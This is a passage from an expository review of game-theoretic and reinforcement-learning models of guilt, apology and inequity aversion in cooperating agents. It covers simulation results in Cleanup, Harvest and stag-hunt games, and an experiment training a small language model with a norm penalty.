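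Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues also let agents differ in how much they paid when apologizing and how much they demanded before forgiving. Agents that demanded more than they offered always did badly, because two of them would never forgive each other. The payments that evolved were in the same range as before, and they mattered most when mistakes were common. Apology and forgiveness mattered less when cooperation brought little benefit relative to its cost.

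### Apology with and without an agreement

Agreements in this model always penalize offenders, which leaves open whether apologies would work without the penalty. *Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013), an earlier paper from the same group, compares the two cases. A player using its main strategy gives up 1 point to propose an agreement, cooperates, and gives their partner 2 points whenever they defect by mistake. If the partner defects without compensating the player, the relationship ends and the partner owes a penalty of 2.5 points. If the partner refuses the agreement, the two do not play.

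This strategy competed with unconditional cooperators and several kinds of defector. Some defectors refused agreements, some accepted them but defected without apologising, and some were fakers that paid after each defection and then defected again. With an error rate of 5%, the population spent 75% of its time with everyone using this strategy and 5% with everyone faking. Without agreements and penalties, this strategy's share was only 23%. Fakers still had only 8%, and defectors that never apologised were the most common, with 48%.

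The paper's payoff formula probably exaggerates this drop. Under the stated rules, a defector that does not apologise gains 2 points from an apologiser once, and then the relationship ends. That is 0.2 points per round over an average game of ten rounds, but the formula gives the defector about 1.05. Two apologisers earn about 1 point per round from each other. Apology may therefore depend less on formal agreements than these figures suggest. Rosenstock and O'Connor's agents have no such agreements, and permanent retaliation serves as the penalty.

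To work against fakers without an agreement, the payment has to exceed the cost of cooperating, which is 1 point in this example. With an agreement, it must also cover part of the cost of arranging the agreement, which raises the threshold to about 1.08 points. The most successful payments were far higher with agreements than without, and they increased as cooperation became more valuable.

Han and colleagues also tested their strategy against tit-for-tat, which the guilt models left out. The same population included generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes cooperates after a defection, and win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move if that went well and otherwise changes it. The apologising strategy did best across error rates up to 20%, and when the researchers removed it, defectors prevailed. This is better evidence for apology than a contest with defectors alone, but the comparison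 was uneven because only the apologising strategy could propose agreements and refuse to play with agents that declined them. Some of its success may come from avoiding defectors.

In *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, a review of the group's work, Pereira, Han and Lopes (2021) report that raising the penalty helps only until it roughly equals the cost of the agreement plus the benefit of cooperation. They also report that prior agreements promote cooperation better than punishment afterwards alone.

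### Frank's argument about signals

One defence against fakers is to make apologies costly. The other is to make them hard to fake, and the economist Robert Frank gave an influential account of how emotions might do this. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) begins with blushing. A blush may reveal a lie and embarrass the liar, but people may gain a great deal in situations that require trust if others know that they blush.

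His argument concerns ventures in which people must commit to something they will later be tempted not to do. Suppose two people could run a profitable business together, but each will have chances to cheat without getting caught. A promise not to cheat gives little assurance, because breaking it will be profitable. Someone who would feel guilty enough about cheating has a reason to keep the promise anyway. If others can recognise this disposition, they will choose that person as a partner, and the income from being trusted can exceed what the person gives up by not cheating.

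People must therefore be able to recognise the disposition, and cheats must find it hard to imitate. Collins explains in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, a summary of Frank's later book, that if an emotion were easy to copy, people would stop relying on it and copying it would no longer bring a benefit. In Rosenstock and O'Connor's model, a disposition that is hard to imitate corresponds to a low p. They do not set p at zero, partly because guilt, unlike some emotions, has no standard facial expression or posture.

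Experiments support part of this argument. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) pooled six studies in which people talked for 10 to 30 minutes before playing a prisoner's dilemma they knew was coming. Participants predicted each other's choices slightly better than chance. The odds that they predicted cooperation were about 2.2 times as high for partners who cooperated as for partners who defected. For example, if people expected cooperation from 70% of cooperators, they would expect it from about 52% of defectors.

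In some settings, even this weak ability disappears. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected During Small Talk With Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) asked people to predict their conversation partners' choices in a game that followed the conversation, and showed recordings to other people. Only viewers who did not know about the game came close to beating chance. Crossed arms, leaning back and touching the hands or face did not predict defection, although other researchers had proposed them as signs of it.

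Predicting partners' choices better than chance may not be enough to give cooperators an advantage. Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Altruists with Green Beards*, found that people could predict their partners' choices to some extent, but selfish players still earned more than conditional cooperators. On that evidence, evolution would favour the selfish players. This is a serious objection by Frank's own standard, which he describes in a reply (Frank, 2005): economists may attribute extra motives to people only if those motives plausibly do not hold them back in competition for resources.

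The objection applies mainly to single encounters, where a faker needs to succeed only once. Weak detection is more useful when encounters repeat. If each fake apology has an independent 95% chance of working, the chance that 19 in a row will all work is only about 38%.

### Apologies that cost nothing

Frank's argument depends on people having limited control over their faces and voices, but a program can produce the same apology whether it is about to cooperate or defect. For text messages between programs, c and d are close to zero and p is close to one. Guilt-prone play is not stable under those conditions in Rosenstock and O'Connor's model. Partners in the model also believe every honest apology but only some fake ones, which gives guilt-prone agents an advantage that software may lack. If the messages are identical, a partner that rejects 5% of fake apologies will also reject 5% of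 honest ones.

Repetition may not help much either. In the model, partners get a fresh chance to detect each fake, but a program that fools a particular filter once can send the same message again. Suppose that 95% of fakers fool their partner every time and the other 5% never do. Fakers' first apologies still succeed 95% of the time on average, but with an average of 20 rounds, programs would have to give up about 0.9 points per apology to keep fakers out, rather than about 0.03, which is nearly as much as if partners believed every fake.

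*Predictable and predictive emotions* describes evidence that anonymous strangers who have broken someone's trust can often regain it with promises and apologies that require little sacrifice. Accepting these may be reasonable among people, whose words often reflect their intentions, but it is risky with a language model.

Frank's more general point, that an apology helps when it gives evidence of how the agent will behave, still applies to software. A program's wording cannot provide that evidence, but a payment to the victim can if the money matters to whoever controls the agent. A partner might also read the program's code and test how it behaves after a mistake, which could in principle reveal more than a blush reveals about a person. The partner would need to know that the code it inspected is the code that is running.

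A record of past behaviour helps only if the agent cannot easily discard it. If an agent loses its partners' trust, its operator can open a new account with a clean record. Agents on a trading platform could prevent this by requiring newcomers to leave a deposit, which they would forfeit if they defected and refused to compensate their partners. The deposit would have to exceed what an agent could gain by cheating before anyone stopped it, and someone would have to decide which defections were accidents.

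## Guilt as a penalty for gaining more than others

Unlike the hand-written strategies described so far, a reinforcement learner needs a guilt penalty that a program can compute at every step. Harm is hard to measure, so one influential kind of penalty uses scores, which are easy to compare, and takes points from an agent whenever it is ahead of the others.

The formula comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who proposed in 1999 that many people dislike unequal outcomes, a preference that economists call *inequity aversion*. In a group of N players, where r_i is player i's payoff, player i's utility is

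U_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0),

with both sums running over the other players. The first penalty applies when others have more than i, and α is the *envy weight*. The second applies when i has more than others, and β is the *guilt weight* (it has nothing to do with the β of the imitation rule). Fehr and Schmidt argued that most people mind being behind more than being ahead, which would make α larger than β, although later evidence is mixed. The guilt weight normally stays below 1. With two players, the one that is ahead has a utility of (1 − β)r_i + βr_j, so at β = 1 its own payoff would no longer count.

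### The dilemma becomes a stag hunt

Suppose programs A and B share a server and have these preferences. If A grabs while B shares, A finishes three more jobs than B and loses 3β points, which leaves it with 3 − 3β. If A had shared, it would have scored 2. A therefore no longer gains by grabbing from a sharer once β reaches 1/3. In any prisoner's dilemma, this threshold is (T − R)/(T − S).

| Outcome | A's jobs | A's utility | With β = 0.5, α = 0 | With β = 0.5, α = 0.5 |
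|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both share | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A grabs, B shares | 3 | 3 − 3β | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Both grab | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A shares, B grabs | 0 | −3α | 0 | −1.5 |

Guilt gives A no reason to share with a B that grabs. If both grab, their scores are equal and neither incurs a penalty, so A gets 1 point by grabbing and at most 0 by sharing. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium however large β is. With β at 0.5, mutual sharing is now the best outcome for both programs, and the game becomes a stag hunt. The penalty works like social guilt in that A can still defect on a defector without losing points. A has to see B's score, but it doesn't have to detect B's guilt.

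What A should do now depends on what it expects. If A thinks B will share with probability q, sharing is the better choice when

q ≥ (1 + 3α)/(3α + 3β).

This is a special case of a condition that *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) derives for any prisoner's dilemma. With a guilt weight β of 0.5 and no envy, A has to be at least 67% sure that B will cooperate before it cooperates itself. Adding an envy weight α of 0.5 raises this to 83%, because envy adds to A's loss from being exploited. If α is at least as large as β, as Fehr and Schmidt expected, the requirement stays above two thirds for any β below 1.

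An altruist, whose utility is its own payoff plus a fraction of its partner's, doesn't have this problem. In the server game, if A is an altruist and that fraction is above one half, sharing is its better choice whatever B does. But a B that always grabs can exploit A forever. Guilt about being ahead lets A defend itself, but it makes cooperation depend on trust.

An experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, which Hashidate cites, fits the formula reasonably well. They kept T at 7, P at 2 and S at 1 and raised the reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, which lowers the guilt threshold from 0.67 to 0.17. Cooperation rose from 23% to 60%. Altruism also predicts a rise, so the result is not specific evidence for guilt.

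Hashidate also examines which expectations are self-fulfilling in a population whose members have different envy and guilt weights. In one example, the payoffs are 2, 1, 0 and −2, envy weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and guilt weights between 0 and 3. If everyone expects defection, everyone defects, but if everyone expects 86% of the others to cooperate, 86% do. However, Hashidate's own definition requires guilt weights to be at most 1. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1 instead, the same calculation leaves universal defection as the only possibility.

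Doubt can also undo cooperation. Hashidate considers players who do not fully trust their beliefs about the population and so lean towards a worst case, in which partners have less guilt and more envy. In the example, players who trust their beliefs completely expect 58% of the population to be on the cooperative side of the dividing line. This falls to 29% with some distrust and to 0.4% with a lot. These results are purely theoretical and cover a single round, but they suggest that installing guilt in two agents may achieve nothing if neither expects the other to cooperate.

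### From one round to a thousand steps

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) brought the formula into multi-agent reinforcement learning in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, and later work on such penalties builds on theirs. They wanted agents to cooperate in games resembling simple video games, where an agent must learn how to move around and collect things as well as whether to cooperate.

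Such games offer no single moment for comparing payoffs. If one agent eats an apple at step 40 and another at step 43, a step-by-step comparison would put each of them ahead in turn. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave every agent a running score that fades over time:

e_j(t) = δ × e_j(t − 1) + r_j(t).

Here r_j(t) is what agent j earned at step t, and δ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old rewards fade. In the paper, δ is the product of two settings, one of which is the learner's discount factor. At every step, each agent sees everyone's running score and receives its own reward minus the envy and guilt penalties, which the program computes from the running scores instead of the payoffs.

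In a search over possible weights, Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Even with a guilt weight as small as 0.05, the penalty can add up because it recurs for as long as the lead lasts. If δ were 0.95, for example, a lead of one apple over everyone else would produce penalties of 0.05, 0.0475 and so on, which total one point, the value of the apple.

### Cleanup and Harvest

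The experiments used two games, each with five agents on a grid, where collecting an apple earns 1 point. In *Cleanup*, apples grow in a field fed by a separate body of water that slowly fills with waste. Fewer apples grow as the waste builds up, and above a certain level none do. Agents can clean the water, but cleaning earns no points and takes them away from the apples. Each agent does best by staying in the field while others clean, but if they all stay there, apples eventually stop growing.

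In *Harvest*, apples grow back only near other apples. At each step, an empty spot has a 5% chance of producing a new apple if at least three apples are nearby, 2% if there are two and 0.5% if there is one. Agents that pick quickly earn more at first but can permanently strip an area of apples. In both games, an agent can also fine another, which takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the agent imposing the fine.

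Standard learners failed to cooperate well in either game. Guilt made a large difference in Cleanup, where groups of five guilt-prone agents reached a high total reward and two of the five consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. Envy did not help in that game. In Harvest, guilt brought only a small improvement even when all five agents had it, while envy brought a much larger one. A single envious agent was enough to produce this improvement because it fined agents that took more than it did, but the group lost much of its reward to fines.

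Hughes and colleagues explain the difference by what an agent can do to reduce the penalty. In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can clean, which produces apples for the others to eat, and agents soon learn this by trial and error. In Harvest, the agent would have to refrain from eating particular apples, and whether that helps anyone depends on a layout that keeps changing. Another, simpler reason may be that agents can strip Harvest bare at equal speed, in which case nobody is ahead and the guilt penalty is zero. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result with two selfish learners, which exhausted the apples in Harvest and still scored 0.99 on an equality scale with a maximum of 1.

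Guilt worked in Cleanup only if most of the group had it. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable", and their appendix gives a theoretical argument for why so many are needed. Suppose a share s of a large group cooperates, and in the short run a free rider earns d while a cooperator earns a smaller amount, c. The free rider is then s(d − c) above the group's average. If guilt subtracts w times that lead from the free rider's reward, cooperating becomes the better choice when w × s is greater than 1. If w is 2, more than half of the group has to be cooperating already. When hardly anyone cooperates, a free rider is barely above the average, so the guilt penalty is small.

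The success in Cleanup may not be very robust either. Wei and colleagues ran a harder version with two agents, in which half of all attempts to clean failed. Agents penalized both for getting more than the other and for getting less divided the rewards more equally than selfish learners (0.60 compared with 0.34 on the same scale) but cleaned no more. Both agents became cleaners in only two of ten runs. Wei and colleagues report that inequity aversion mainly led the free rider to leave some apples for the other agent. When the agents combined a preference for equality with altruism, both cleaned in nine of ten runs and the total reward more than doubled. Agents in Cleanup also need a reason to produce more, which a dislike of inequality does not provide by itself.

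### Why a late penalty fails

Hughes and colleagues also delayed the penalty so that it reached the agent some time after the lead that caused it, and the benefit of guilt in Cleanup disappeared. They take this as evidence that guilt helps with *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which earlier action led to a later reward or loss. An agent that stays in the apple field gains at once, while the damage from the uncleaned waste comes later, falls on everyone and depends on what four other agents were doing, so learners struggle to connect the damage to the choice to stay. Without the delay, the guilt penalty arrives while the agent is still eating, so the agent can learn from it without having to trace a later loss back over many steps.

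The test shows that the penalty must be prompt to work. It is weaker evidence for the explanation, because a learner has trouble linking a late penalty to the act that triggered it, so the penalty might fail even in a game without long-term damage. Either way, guilt computed from an audit long after the event is unlikely to change this kind of learner much.

### Estimating what others gained

Agents in these experiments can read each other's rewards, which they usually could not do outside a simulation. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes this access. Each agent learns from its own experience to predict the reward for a given action in a given situation. It then uses what another agent saw and did to estimate what it would have earned in that agent's place. These estimates replace the true rewards in the running scores, and the penalty formula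 stays the same.

One version of the penalty also counts expected future rewards. The agent estimates another agent's future rewards as what it would itself expect to earn from that agent's current position. In Cleanup, an agent that has just cleaned has earned nothing yet but may soon have apples to eat, so comparing only past rewards exaggerates the gap between cleaners and eaters.

Mohamed and colleagues trained groups of five in Cleanup and averaged the results over eight runs:

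| Type of agent | Group's total reward | Poorest agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| No social preference | 248 | 5 |
| Inequity aversion with true rewards | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity aversion with estimates and look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 |
| Bonus for others' true rewards, no aversion to gaps | 1,530 | 0 |

With estimates and look-ahead, every agent ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. Agents with a simple bonus for others' rewards produced more in total, but two of them did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest agent ate nothing. Guilt about being ahead thus spread the work more evenly than the bonus did.

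Surprisingly, agents using estimated rewards did better than agents given the true rewards. When Mohamed and colleagues gave agents the true rewards and a strong penalty for being ahead, the agents avoided a lead by not eating at all, so only a weak penalty was usable. But the agents with true rewards also had no look-ahead. Adding look-ahead to the estimates roughly doubled the group's reward, so the advantage may come from look-ahead rather than the estimates.

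The look-ahead also works badly when agents can see only part of the map. With a 15-by-15 window, the size Hughes and colleagues used, the version that had done best earned nothing. Adding a memory raised its score to about 400 points. The reward estimates were still accurate, but the look-ahead misjudged positions on parts of the map that the agent could not see, and agents reacted to leads that did not exist. Agents with true rewards and no look-ahead still earned 573.

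In Harvest, now with seven agents, inequity aversion did badly. Agents that saw the true rewards either almost stopped eating or fined each other heavily. Their total averaged −1,935 and varied enormously between runs. Agents that used estimated rewards and look-ahead had a total of 271, somewhat above the 211 of agents without a social preference, but their poorest agent got 0.3 points, compared with 28 without the preference.

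The method has other limits. It works best when all agents earn rewards for the same things, though it still helped when two of the five agents in Cleanup valued apples twice as highly as the rest. During training, every agent receives the others' observations and actions, which competing companies would be unlikely to share.

A third game shows that guilt can leave very unequal results in place if agents compare their scores only over a short period. In *Escape Room*, three of five agents have to pull a lever, losing 1 point each, so that the other two can leave and earn 10 each. Inequity-averse agents learned to do this perfectly, but the same three pulled it every time because running scores restart with each episode. When Mohamed and colleagues added a record of who had been ahead in earlier episodes, the agents shared the task, and the worst-off one gained about 1.3 points per episode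 instead of losing 1. The group's total fell from the maximum of 17 points to 13, because the agents had no signal for whose turn it was and often the wrong number pulled.

### Guilt or a taste for equality

Hughes and colleagues describe the β term as a simplified model of guilt, an interpretation they take from behavioural economics. If guilt is a response to having harmed someone or broken a norm, the penalty often applies in the wrong cases. In one of their smaller experiments, all the apples start in one agent's room, and that agent can press a button to send the uneaten ones to a second agent. The first agent has done nothing wrong, so sharing is generous rather than a way to make amends. Agents with the guilt penalty pressed the button significantly more often than standard learners, although this could only lower their own score.

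The opposite error is worse for safety. An agent that harms someone richer but still has less than them incurs no guilt penalty. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that combines both errors. Two prisoners can each stay silent or betray the other, but the second has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If both stay silent, the first serves one year and the second six. If only the second betrays, the first serves three years and the second five. The first prisoner still serves two years less than the second, so the guilt penalty applies to the victim instead of the betrayer.

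If only the first prisoner betrays, the first serves zero years and the second eight. If both betray, they serve two and seven. With β above 1/3 and no envy, the first prisoner does best to stay silent whatever the second does. The second does best to betray whatever the first does, because they are always behind and β never affects them. The formula no longer protects against defectors as it did for program A, because that protection depended on both players having the same payoffs.

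Demir and colleagues found similar problems in learning agents when they ran Harvest with ten agents, half of which earned 0.5 points per apple and half 1.5. With inequity aversion, the low earners fell behind, incurred heavy envy penalties and stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. With a related method that rewards agents for matching the group's average, low earners reduced the gap by targeting high earners with a beam that removed them from the game for 25 steps.

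The remedy is to rate each agent's result from 0 to 1, between its own worst and best results so far, before comparing agents. The betrayed prisoner then scores 0 and the betrayer 1, so the guilt penalty falls on the betrayer. Designers can also give stronger penalties to agents that can affect others more, and agents can pass on what they know about others that are out of sight. With these changes, both types of agent cooperated in Harvest. In a second game, where an agent loses points when another takes a coin of its colour, both learned to collect only coins of their own colour.

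The β term is therefore better described as a taste for equality. It coincides with guilt when agents start out equal and can get ahead only by leaving the work to others. Cleanup meets these conditions, so it is fair to count its results as evidence that a guilt-like penalty can raise cooperation. They are much weaker evidence about safety. A trading program with this term would incur no penalty for cheating a company richer than its own operator. Rescaling the scores would help if the program gained unusually much from cheating, but the penalty would still depend on how much each party has and not on who caused the difference, unlike a penalty based on the harm done or on what the partner had reason to expect.

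## Guilt as a penalty for harming or disappointing a partner

A guilt penalty can also depend on what the partner expected. Under such a rule, a trading program would incur guilt for cheating a company richer than its own operator, because the company would get less than it had counted on. Economists call the dislike of disappointing others *guilt aversion*. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, define it for games in general. Player i lets player j down if i's choice leaves j with less money than j expected before the game began. If j expected E_j and gets m_j, the shortfall is

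D_j = max(E_j − m_j, 0).

Some of the shortfall may be beyond i's control, so i's guilt, G_ij, is D_j minus the smallest shortfall that i could have brought about. Player i's utility is then

u_i = m_i − θ × G_ij,

where m_i is i's own payoff and θ is the guilt weight.

In the server game, suppose B shares and expects A to share too, and so expects to finish two jobs. If A grabs, B finishes none. A's utility is then 3 − 2θ, compared with 2 for sharing, so A does better to share when θ exceeds 1/2. Now suppose B shares but is sure that A will grab. Grabbing does B the same harm, but A incurs no guilt because B expected to finish no jobs.

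A therefore needs to estimate what B expects A to do. This estimate is a *second-order belief*, a belief about another player's belief. In standard game theory, payoffs depend only on what the players do. *Psychological game theory*, which John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced in 1989, lets payoffs also depend on beliefs. If A thinks that B expects it to share with probability q, then B expects 2q jobs, and sharing is A's better choice only if θ > 1/(2q). The weight θ must exceed 1 when q is 0.5, and 5 when q is 0.1.

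A guilt penalty for disappointing a partner treats habitual offenders leniently. If an agent always grabs resources, its partners soon come to expect it and are no longer disappointed, so the agent's guilt fades while the harm continues. Partners also gain a reason to exaggerate their expectations.

### How guilt aversion changes a game

Guilt aversion can make cooperation stable while leaving defection stable too. Battigalli and Dufwenberg prove that if players move simultaneously and chance plays no part, every equilibrium in which selfish players do not randomise remains an equilibrium at any guilt weight. If A and B both grab, as both expected, each gets the one job it expected, so neither has reason to feel guilty. A large enough weight also makes mutual sharing an equilibrium, and in the server game a weight of 1/2 is enough.

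Guilt can have a stronger effect when players take turns. Suppose Ann can end a game at once, with $1 for herself and $2 for Bob, or pass the decision to Bob. Bob can end it with nothing for Ann and $1 for himself, or pass it back to Ann, who then either splits $6 equally or keeps it all. A selfish Ann would keep it all, so Bob would end the game if he got the chance, and Ann therefore ends it first. But suppose Ann has a guilt weight θ above 1.5 and knows that Bob expected $2. Keeping everything would then be worth 6 − 2θ to her, which is less than the 3 she gets from splitting. Bob can now safely pass the decision back, so both end up with $3, and the bad equilibrium in which Ann ends the game at once disappears.

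When outcomes depend on chance, guilt aversion creates a bias towards caution. In another of Battigalli and Dufwenberg's examples, Ann chooses for Bob between a safe $5 and a gamble that pays $0 or $12 with equal probability. If Bob thinks she will gamble, he expects $6 on average. The gamble leaves him $6 short of that half the time, or $3 short on average, while the safe option always leaves him $1 short. A guilt-averse Ann with no money of her own at stake will choose the safe option, which costs Bob $1 on average.

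Battigalli and Dufwenberg also define *guilt from blame*, in which a player dislikes others believing that it meant to let them down. Suppose Ann and Bob can each steal $2 from Cleo, who sees only that the money has gone. With ordinary guilt, any guilt weight above 1 will stop either from stealing alone. With guilt from blame, Cleo has to divide her suspicion between them, so at least one would get no more than half the blame and might need a weight of 2 to be deterred. Like shame, this kind of guilt gets weaker when others cannot work out who is responsible. A designer who wants an agent to behave well when unobserved should therefore choose ordinary guilt.

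### A learner that estimates expectations

In *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) built guilt aversion into agents that learn to play the stag hunt. In one version, two hunters get 40 points each if both hunt the stag and 20 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts hares, that hunter gets 30 and the other gets nothing.

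Each agent keeps two beliefs. One is p, the probability that its partner hunts the stag. The other is q, the probability that, in the agent's estimate, the partner gives to the agent hunting the stag. After each game, the agent goes through these steps:

1. It receives a label for each player's strategy, cooperative or uncooperative.
2. It works out what a selfish partner would have done given q. With these payoffs, such a partner hunts the stag only if q is above 2/3. The agent's confidence in this reasoning rises if the prediction was right and falls if it was wrong.
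3. It moves p towards the prediction and q towards what it actually did itself. The more confident it is, the further it moves them.
4. It calculates the payoff its partner expected, φ = 40pq + 30(1 − p)q + 20(1 − p)(1 − q).
5. It subtracts θ × max(φ − r, 0) from its own payoff, where r is what the partner got.
6. It moves its estimate of the value of its chosen action towards the reduced payoff plus the discounted payoff it expects next. In larger games, a neural network replaces the table of estimates.

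For example, if p is 0.5 and q is 0.6, then φ = 12 + 9 + 4 = 25. Suppose the partner hunts hares. If the agent also hunts hares, the partner gets 20, 5 less than expected, and the agent's payoff after guilt is 20 − 5θ. If the agent hunts the stag instead, it catches nothing, but its partner gets 30 and the agent incurs no guilt. Hunting the stag is better if 0 > 20 − 5θ, which requires a guilt weight θ above 4. If the partner hunts the stag, joining it is the agent's best choice even without guilt. An agent with a guilt weight above 4 therefore hunts the stag whatever its partner does, and hunting the stag together is the only equilibrium.

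The required weight rises steeply as expectations fall, reaching 20 at φ = 21. If φ is 20 or less, no weight is large enough, because a partner that hunts hares alongside the agent gets at least what it expected. When p and q are equal, this happens at values of 1/3 or lower. Guilt can therefore help two agents that half trust each other, but if both expect little, it cannot rule out mutual hare hunting until their expectations rise.

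Nguyen and colleagues hold φ fixed in their argument, which explains why this result seems to contradict Battigalli and Dufwenberg's proof that bad equilibria survive in simultaneous games like the stag hunt. But two agents that settled into hunting hares would come to expect 20 points each, and their guilt would vanish. The penalty can push learners away from hares while expectations are still high, but it doesn't eliminate the bad equilibrium.

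The order of the steps also weakens the penalty. The agent updates its beliefs before it computes its guilt, so letting its partner down lowers the standard for judging that act. If its confidence is 0.5 in the example above, hunting hares cuts p to 0.25 and q to 0.3. That lowers φ from 25 to 20.25, and the weight needed to deter the agent rises from 4 to 80.

Nguyen and colleagues used a weight of 200 in their first experiment. At φ = 25, hunting hares with a partner would take 1,000 points off the agent's reward, in a game whose highest payoff is 40. Pairs of agents played 500 steps, starting from many probabilities of hunting the stag. Agents that updated q cooperated more than guilt-averse agents that never did, especially when both partners started with a low probability. In a second experiment, agents met random partners for 5,000 rounds. Groups of guilt-averse agents earned more than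 groups playing a version of win-stay, lose-shift. Putting one guilt-averse agent into a small group of win-stay, lose-shift players also raised that group's rewards.

In another version of the stag hunt, agents move around a 4-by-4 grid and must reach the stag at the same moment. Selfish learners did not learn to do this, and when they started near the hares, they soon learned to catch those instead. Inequity-averse agents learned to cooperate about as quickly as guilt-averse ones when they started near the stag, but more slowly when they started near the hares, where the agents that updated both beliefs learned fastest. Nguyen and colleagues then added the mechanism to an existing exploration method in a game where agents gain 300 points for killing a dangerous beast and 10 for picking up treasure. Agents with the mechanism learned to attack the beast together sooner, and it also helped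 teams of four.

These results depend on agents being able to see whether a strategy was cooperative, which they rarely could outside a simulation. In the beast game, the program labels an agent cooperative if it attacks the beast at least once in an episode, so an agent might satisfy the guilt rule by attacking only once.

Nguyen and colleagues also did not test these agents with a partner that always hunts hares, which is the partner most likely to exploit them. An agent that hunts the stag regardless would earn nothing with such a partner, while the partner would get 30 points per game instead of 20. Inequity aversion carries less of this risk because it does not penalise an agent for defecting against a defector when their payoffs are equal. They did not test the prisoner's dilemma either, where an agent gains by defecting even if it trusts its partner.

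### Setting the weight from human data

A designer has to choose the guilt weight, and a value such as 200 has no obvious justification. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) tried to measure this weight in people, using data from *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* (Gädeke, Willems and colleagues, 2026). Participants in that experiment chose between a safe sum and a lottery with two equally likely outcomes, sometimes only for themselves and sometimes for themselves and a partner. In other rounds the partner appeared to choose for both, but an algorithm made those decisions. If someone chose the lottery for both, the two players' outcomes were independent. Every few rounds, participants rated their happiness on a 100-point scale.

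Mehta and Shah used data from 40 participants. For each interval between two happiness ratings, they counted how often each type of outcome had occurred. They then used linear regression to predict the change in happiness from these counts, with a separate baseline for each participant. Guilt should make a partner's bad outcome more upsetting to someone who made the choice than to someone who did not, so they used the difference between the regression coefficients for these two cases as the guilt weight (w = 1.118).

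They then trained pairs of agents on a similar task. Over 20 rounds, the agents took turns choosing between a lottery and a safe sum for both of them. If the chooser took the lottery and its partner got less than the lottery's average value, the chooser lost w points for each point of the shortfall. The rule assumes that the partner expected the average, so the agents did not estimate expectations. In a typical lottery, the bad outcome was about 15 points below the average, so a weight w of 1.118 gave an average penalty of 8.4 points. The lottery was therefore worth choosing only if its average value was at least 8.4 points above the safe sum.

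Mehta and Shah compared this weight with three others. The table gives the average results of 1,000 test episodes, in units of 30 points.

| Guilt weight | Safe choices | Reported return | Penalty | Return with penalty added back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 10.1% | 22.7 | 0 | 22.7 |
| 0.5 | 15.0% | 20.4 | 2.1 | 22.5 |
| 1 | 39.8% | 20.1 | 3.1 | 23.2 |
| 1.118 (from human data) | 45.9% | 18.4 | 2.9 | 21.3 |

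People chose the safe option for themselves and a partner 48.4% of the time, and the weight from human data came closest to that rate. Mehta and Shah conclude that human data can set the strength of a social penalty better than a designer's guess.

The estimate behind this conclusion is extremely uncertain, with a standard error of 7.39 and a 95% confidence interval from about −13 to 16. The one-sided p-value is 0.44, meaning that if responsibility had no effect on happiness, an estimate at least this large would occur 44% of the time. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that the result is not significant and treat it as a starting assumption about the weight. Gädeke and colleagues found a clear effect of responsibility in their own analysis of the scanner study (p = 0.0045), so the uncertainty may come from the regression rather than from the participants.

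The weight also has the wrong units. The regression measures happiness points per bad outcome, but the agents' rule multiplies that number by a shortfall in payoff. If participants had rated their happiness from 0 to 10, the same data would have given a weight of about 0.11. Judging by the table, agents with that weight would have behaved much like selfish ones.

The match with human behaviour also covers only one proportion. The share of safe choices rises with the weight across all four conditions, although Mehta and Shah describe the choice of scale as more important than the size of the weight. Trying a few more weights would probably have produced an equally good match without any human data. Mehta and Shah also trained each condition only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

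The human figure does not show that guilt influenced people's choices either. In the scanner study, people took the lottery about as often when choosing only for themselves as when choosing for both players (p = 0.82), so the agents' penalty reproduced a level of caution that people also showed when nobody else was affected. Gädeke and colleagues did find slightly more caution on a partner's behalf in a separate study outside the scanner.

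The drop in returns is smaller than reported, because Mehta and Shah's measure of social welfare, the total of both agents' rewards, appears to include the guilt penalty. Agents with a guilt weight of 0.5 made nearly the same choices as selfish agents, but their reported return was 2.3 lower, which is about the size of their penalty. With the penalty added back, agents with the weight from human data earned about 6% less than selfish agents, rather than the reported 19% less. Agents with a weight of 1 earned slightly more than selfish ones, so the total did not fall steadily as guilt increased. However, a penalty for bad luck can make an agent turn down gambles that would benefit its partner on average, as in Ann's choice for Bob.

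### A penalty for breaking a norm

A norm can be much easier to check than a partner's expectations. In *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) consider combining fixed moral rewards with learned reward models. In a separate experiment, they trained a language model with fixed rewards alone, including a penalty for defecting against a partner that had cooperated in the previous round. To apply this rule, an agent needs to remember only its partner's last move.

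Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, was trained to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. A prompt gave it the payoffs and both players' last moves, and it answered with one of two neutral labels that stood for cooperating and defecting. Its opponent was either tit-for-tat or another copy of the model in training. The first version of the model received only its own payoffs from the game. The second lost 3 points each time it broke the norm and received no other reward. The third received its payoffs minus this penalty, and the fourth received the sum of both players' payoffs.

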